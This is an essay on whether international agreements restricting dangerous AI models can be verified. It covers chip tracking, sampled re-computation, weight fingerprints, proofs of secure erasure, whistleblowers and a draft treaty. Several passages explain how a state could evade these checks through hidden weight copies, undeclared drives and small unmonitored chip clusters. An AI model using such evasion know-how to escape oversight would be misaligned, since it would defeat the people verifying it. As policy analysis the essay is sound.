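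Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can limit what the chips do without reading any code. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a model answering questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with only slow connections between groups. Each group could still run a model, but the groups could not efficiently train a large one together. This would need only networking equipment, cameras and physical inspections, and Scher and Thiergart think it could be ready in under a year.

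A training halt gets harder to verify over time. Developers are learning to spread training across distant sites with slower connections, and better methods keep reducing the chips they need. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 120 in four years, close to the number that intelligence services might miss. The draft treaty would therefore also ban much AI research. That ban would be harder to check, since a few people with ordinary computers can do some of the research.

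### A model the public can no longer use

A foreign government can check a public withdrawal by trying to use the model. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, customers around the world lost access at the same time, and nobody needed an inspector to confirm the shutdown.

The developer might later bring the model back under another name. Scher and Thiergart suggest that outside evaluators repeat earlier tests on whatever model is publicly available and check whether the results are similar enough for it to be the same one. Rival models can have similar scores, so a match would only be a reason to ask questions. But if the new model did as well as the old one on tests of dangerous abilities, other states would have reason to worry whether or not it was the same model.

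Outsiders would have much more trouble detecting access limited to selected users. A developer could give 1,000 vetted scientists access without leaving any public trace, and so could a country that let its own military or intelligence agencies use the model. If a developer never releases a model, other states may not know that it exists. The public learned about Anthropic's Model 2 only because the company chose to reveal it.

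### Use inside a company or government

A model that serves thousands of employees, or that runs as thousands of automated researchers, needs a lot of chips. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors checking such use have to confirm both that the declared uses are what the operator says they are and that there are no large undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

For declared uses, inspectors could repeat a sample of the work:

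1. The operator records what its chips do in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, including which model was running.
2. Inspectors choose some of the records at random.
3. A separate data centre that both sides trust repeats those computations and reports only whether the results match.
4. Inspectors add up the chip time that the records account for and compare it with the total time available.

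If the unexplained time is too short for any serious violation, the operator passes. The comparison can be complicated because a model can give slightly different results when it runs twice on the same input, and chips often do extra operations that the records may leave out.

If 1% of a data centre's work were forbidden, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding some of it, however large the data centre was.

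Inspectors could also attach devices to the cables between chips and compare the traffic with the declared work, or measure how much power the chips draw. But a finished model that is forbidden can look very much like a permitted one. Slow connections between groups of chips prevent training, but they do not stop an existing model from running. Power readings would probably not help either if the two models were similar in size and design, as they might be if one was an updated version of the other.

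Inspectors therefore need a way to identify the weights themselves. Scher and Thiergart describe a protected area in the chip that calculates and signs a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights and code. Inspectors could then check whether a running model was the one people had tested. But even a little extra training changes the hash, so a list of banned hashes would not be enough. It would be safer to list the models that chips may run and treat everything else as a violation. Scher and Thiergart consider such a list possible, but it would need more secure hardware than today's.

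A cruder option is to switch the chips off, which inspectors can confirm quickly. The draft treaty would require this wherever inspectors could not otherwise be confident about what the chips were doing. The shutdown would stop the dangerous model at those sites, but also every harmless one.

### Security

A state that promises to guard a model's weights against foreign intelligence agencies would have to prove that it is doing so to officials from the same foreign governments. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that shows compliance may also make a state less secure. An inspector who learned enough to judge whether a site met SL4 or SL5 would also learn a good deal about how to break into it.

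Inspectors could still check some things from a distance, such as how many sites hold the weights and whether those sites have guards and cameras. They could also monitor the exits. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banning intermediate-range missiles. It let inspectors at former missile factories weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile. Similar checks might detect a truck full of chips, but they would miss a copy of the weights carried in someone's pocket or sent over a network.

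Inspectors would also have trouble finding out whether anyone had already stolen the model. The owner may not know, and a government that did know might keep quiet.

Some of this checking could happen without either side seeing the other's secrets. Harack and colleagues propose installing verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have inspected. Computers there would examine sensitive material and report only whether it complied with the rules. But that data centre would need a model's weights to re-run a sample of its work, so thieves would have one more place to steal them from.

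Other states may need less proof of security than of the other measures, because a government has its own reasons to keep a dangerous model away from rivals and terrorists. Those states can be fairly sure that the government wants to protect the weights, so they would mainly doubt whether it can.

### Why deletion resists proof

Inspectors who watch a company erase a model's weights learn nothing about other copies, each of which works as well as the original. This makes deletion harder to verify than the destruction of a missile, which inspectors know leaves one missile fewer. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a phone.

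A state could easily prove that it still had a model by running it, but no comparable demonstration would prove that it had no copy. Harack and colleagues list the burden of proving a negative as a general challenge in verifying AI agreements.

Computer scientists have a partial solution called a proof of secure erasure. It works by leaving no room on a device for anything else:

1. Both sides agree on how much storage the device has, and they disconnect it from all other machines.
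2. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the device completely.
3. The device stores the random data over whatever was there before. Random data cannot be compressed, so there is no space left for the old contents.
4. The verifier asks for the data back and checks that it is the same.

The verifier needs to ask for only a sample of the random data. Suppose a ten-terabyte drive still held one terabyte of weights. It would have room for only nine-tenths of the random data. If the verifier asked for 100 small pieces from randomly chosen places, the chance that the drive still had all of them would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about three in 100,000.

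This test gives strong evidence about one device if the agreed capacity is right and includes any spare storage. It also destroys everything else on the device. An owner who wanted to keep customer records would first have to move them elsewhere, and inspectors could not tell an encrypted model from encrypted records of the same size.

The proof's greater weakness is that it covers only the devices the owner presents. Suppose a state declares 100,000 drives, one of which holds a hidden copy, and inspectors test 5,000 chosen at random. They have a 5% chance of finding the copy, and would have to test 95,000 drives to raise that to 95%. If the copy is on a drive the state never declared, they will not find it even if they test all 100,000.

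| Where the copies are | Chance that 5,000 tests find at least one |
|---|---|
| One of the 100,000 declared drives | 5% |
| Ten of the declared drives | 40% |
| 100 of the declared drives | 99.4% |
| Undeclared drives only | 0% |

Sampling would therefore work fairly well for catching a careless developer that had left old backups across its data centres, but poorly for catching a government that deliberately kept one copy. Random checks on computing work do better because a large violation uses many chips for a long time and so appears in many samples, whereas a stored file only has to be in one place.

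That leaves people as the most likely source of evidence. A whistleblower could reveal a hidden copy, but Baker and colleagues caution that the chance of this depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Scher and colleagues note that OpenAI listed 470 contributors when it announced GPT-5. If each person in a secret training project of that size had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be about 99%. At the same rate, if only three people knew about a hidden drive, the chance would be 3%.

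### The options compared

| What a state promises | What outsiders could check | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| To stop large training runs | Chips, power use, data traffic, the activities of hundreds of staff | Small or widely scattered runs, which become more useful as methods improve |
| To withdraw a model from the public | Whether anyone can still sign up and use it | Access for a selected few |
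| To restrict large-scale internal use | Chip time, samples of work and, with better hardware, which model is running | Use on a small number of chips |
| To guard the weights | The number of sites, their gates and some procedures | Earlier thefts, and weaknesses that the state keeps secret |
| To delete the weights | The erasure of each device that the state presents | Every other copy |

An early halt has the same problem with hidden files as deletion if the run has already produced a dangerous checkpoint.

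### How soon the methods could be ready

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart roughly estimated how feasible each method is and how long it would take to prepare. The last column shows how the methods apply to a model that already exists.

| Method | Feasibility | Preparation | Use against a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register chips and count them in data centres | High | Under 1 year | Shows where it could run at scale |
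| Limit connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year | Almost none, since the model can still run |
| Switch chips off | High | Under 1 year | Stops it on those chips, along with all other models |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | High | Under 1 year | Could reveal a hidden copy or secret use |
| Compare a running model's fingerprint | Medium | 1 to 4 years | Identifies an exact copy |
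| Re-run samples of work | Medium | 1 to 5 years | Confirms which model did the declared work |
| Add secure monitoring processors to chips | Medium | 2 to 5 years | Could report or block unapproved models |

Most methods that could be ready within a year find or restrict chips. Methods that could tell a dangerous model from a harmless one would take longer. An agreement to stop training could therefore start with useful checks much sooner than an agreement about how countries use a particular model.

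Researchers disagree about how much states could verify in the near term. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules about data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about verifying an agreement needed very soon, because they think physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, an inspector who is allowed to read the code on existing chips does not need new chips that report what they are doing.

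Much of this disagreement is about politics. Scher and Thiergart assume a worldwide determination to act, similar to the American response to the September 11 attacks. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will be using AI for secret work that an agreement may have to cover. A shocking trial result might move the world closer to the determination Scher and Thiergart assume, but even then a government seems very unlikely to let foreign inspectors read the code of its best models. Scher and Thiergart think such information could become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

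A shared data centre is central to one of the schemes that Harack and colleagues consider possible within a few years, but Scher and Thiergart call computing facilities that both sides trust "a tall order".

Baker and colleagues take a position between the two. They describe six largely separate layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use outside devices that monitor network traffic or measure physical quantities such as power, and three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. They think the last three could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but that a state could probably get around the first three until researchers had made substantial progress.

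The papers also differ on how small a site inspectors need to watch. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to thousands of chips working for several months. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so their methods have to cover small sites too.

Wasil and colleagues see satellite images and energy monitoring as a valuable starting point for finding secret data centres, but accept that a state could disguise a site or split it into smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart would rather track every chip from the factory, where only a few companies are involved. They doubt that searching for hidden buildings would help much unless the sites are very large, with more than about 50,000 chips. Tracking chips seems the better basis for verification, but it works best for new chips. Scher and colleagues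 estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

Researchers also disagree about the value of whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. Wasil and colleagues warn that a government might stop employees from contacting inspectors, and suggest regular in-person interviews. The optimistic view is reasonable for a large training project, but less so for a single hidden copy of a model.

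### What MIRI's draft treaty does about existing models

Scher and colleagues drafted an international agreement to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. A council, initially consisting of the United States and China, would run the agreement. The agreement would halt the training of more capable models but let people keep using existing ones.

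That was partly a concession to what states could enforce. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had been trained with more computing power than the draft would allow, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues concluded that it wasn't feasible to stop people from using those models, but that states could stop people from making large changes to them. The draft therefore limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ operations.

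They also write that it is "much easier to verify whether a new AI is being created" than to verify that an existing one is not doing something dangerous. They could accept weaker verification of existing models because those of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence.

None of the draft treaty's 15 articles requires anyone to delete a model's weights, and its rules on destruction are for hardware. A country that scraps AI chips has to do so under supervision and obtain a certificate. A country that leaves the treaty has to hand over its large groups of chips or make them permanently unusable. A country that leaves may keep its model files, but they are of limited use without chips to run them.

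A late trial result would undermine this approach, because the danger would come from a model that the treaty lets people use. Scher and colleagues write that if someone has already trained a system that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which is more invasive. They give this as a reason to stop before such systems exist.

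The draft's inspections suit data centres better than files. If there were credible evidence of a violation, a country would have to admit inspectors to the suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Officials could watch the site in the meantime and search people and vehicles as they left. A large data centre can't be moved in 24 hours, but a terabyte of data can be sent over a fast network in minutes. The council would also have to approve each inspection unanimously, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Each could still rely on its own intelligence services.

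### Checking only for large-scale use

If nobody can prove that a state has deleted a model, other states might settle for checking that nobody runs it on a large scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 16 H100s can serve 1,000 people at once, and that 1% of a model's 300 million users are active at any moment. Serving those 3 million people would take 48,000 chips, which inspectors would have a good chance of noticing.

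Monitoring chips would help counter the danger from mass access, which trials with beginners measure. But other states could see a public service anyway, since its customers have to be able to find it. Monitoring would mainly add a check on secret large-scale use, such as thousands of copies of the model doing AI research or looking for software vulnerabilities.

Monitoring under the draft treaty would not stop a small group from running one copy of a finished model. The treaty leaves sets of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, partly because they would need two years to reach its limit on training. But 16 H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so they could hold a one-terabyte model and start running it the same day. They cost about $500,000 in 2025. Even the lower estimate of the number of smuggled chips would be enough for 6,250 such sets.

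Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to eight chips. That would leave too little memory for this model, but smaller models can eventually match it, and more sites would be harder to find.

One copy of the model might be enough to help make a biological weapon. A few people working in a laboratory need good advice, and a single copy can answer their questions much faster than they can run experiments.

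Whether the fallback of checking for large-scale use is adequate depends on who has the weights and what the model can do for them. A state with a weapons programme already employs trained biologists, so it would gain little from a model that only brings beginners up to a basic standard. If such a model stays well guarded, the fallback may be enough. It would not be enough if the model could replace a world-leading specialist, because a state could use one secret copy to design a weapon it could not have designed before. It would also fail if terrorists stole the weights. Other governments might therefore be unwilling to accept the fallback after a trial that tested only beginners.

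### Tracking copies from the start

To supervise all use of a model, inspectors would have to know about every running copy and make sure each one had the agreed oversight. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to keep the weights in a few closely monitored sites, with security strong enough to stop the developer's own staff from taking a copy. MIRI's *Summary* of their work, published in March 2026, repeats that supervising all use is difficult but may be possible if the weights are secure in a small number of data centres.

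They also consider encrypting the weights so that only certain chips can read them, although those chips may not be secure enough. A more speculative idea is to run a small part of the model's calculations only in one central, monitored data centre. Copies elsewhere would not work unless someone reproduced that part.

Arrangements like these could also make deletion easier to verify. If the weights had been encrypted since training and had never left the monitored sites, inspectors could watch the developer destroy every copy of the key. They would still have to trust the records of where the weights and keys had been, but they would not have to search the country for hidden copies of the weights.

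Inspectors would have to start tracking copies during training, for every model that might later turn out to be dangerous. If they started only after a late trial result, they could not trace every copy already made. The draft treaty includes some of the necessary access for medium-sized training runs. American and Chinese inspectors would be present at the site and approve each run before it began, but they could not remove storage devices or data. The treaty's technical body could also ask for checkpoints, but each one it received would be another copy to guard.
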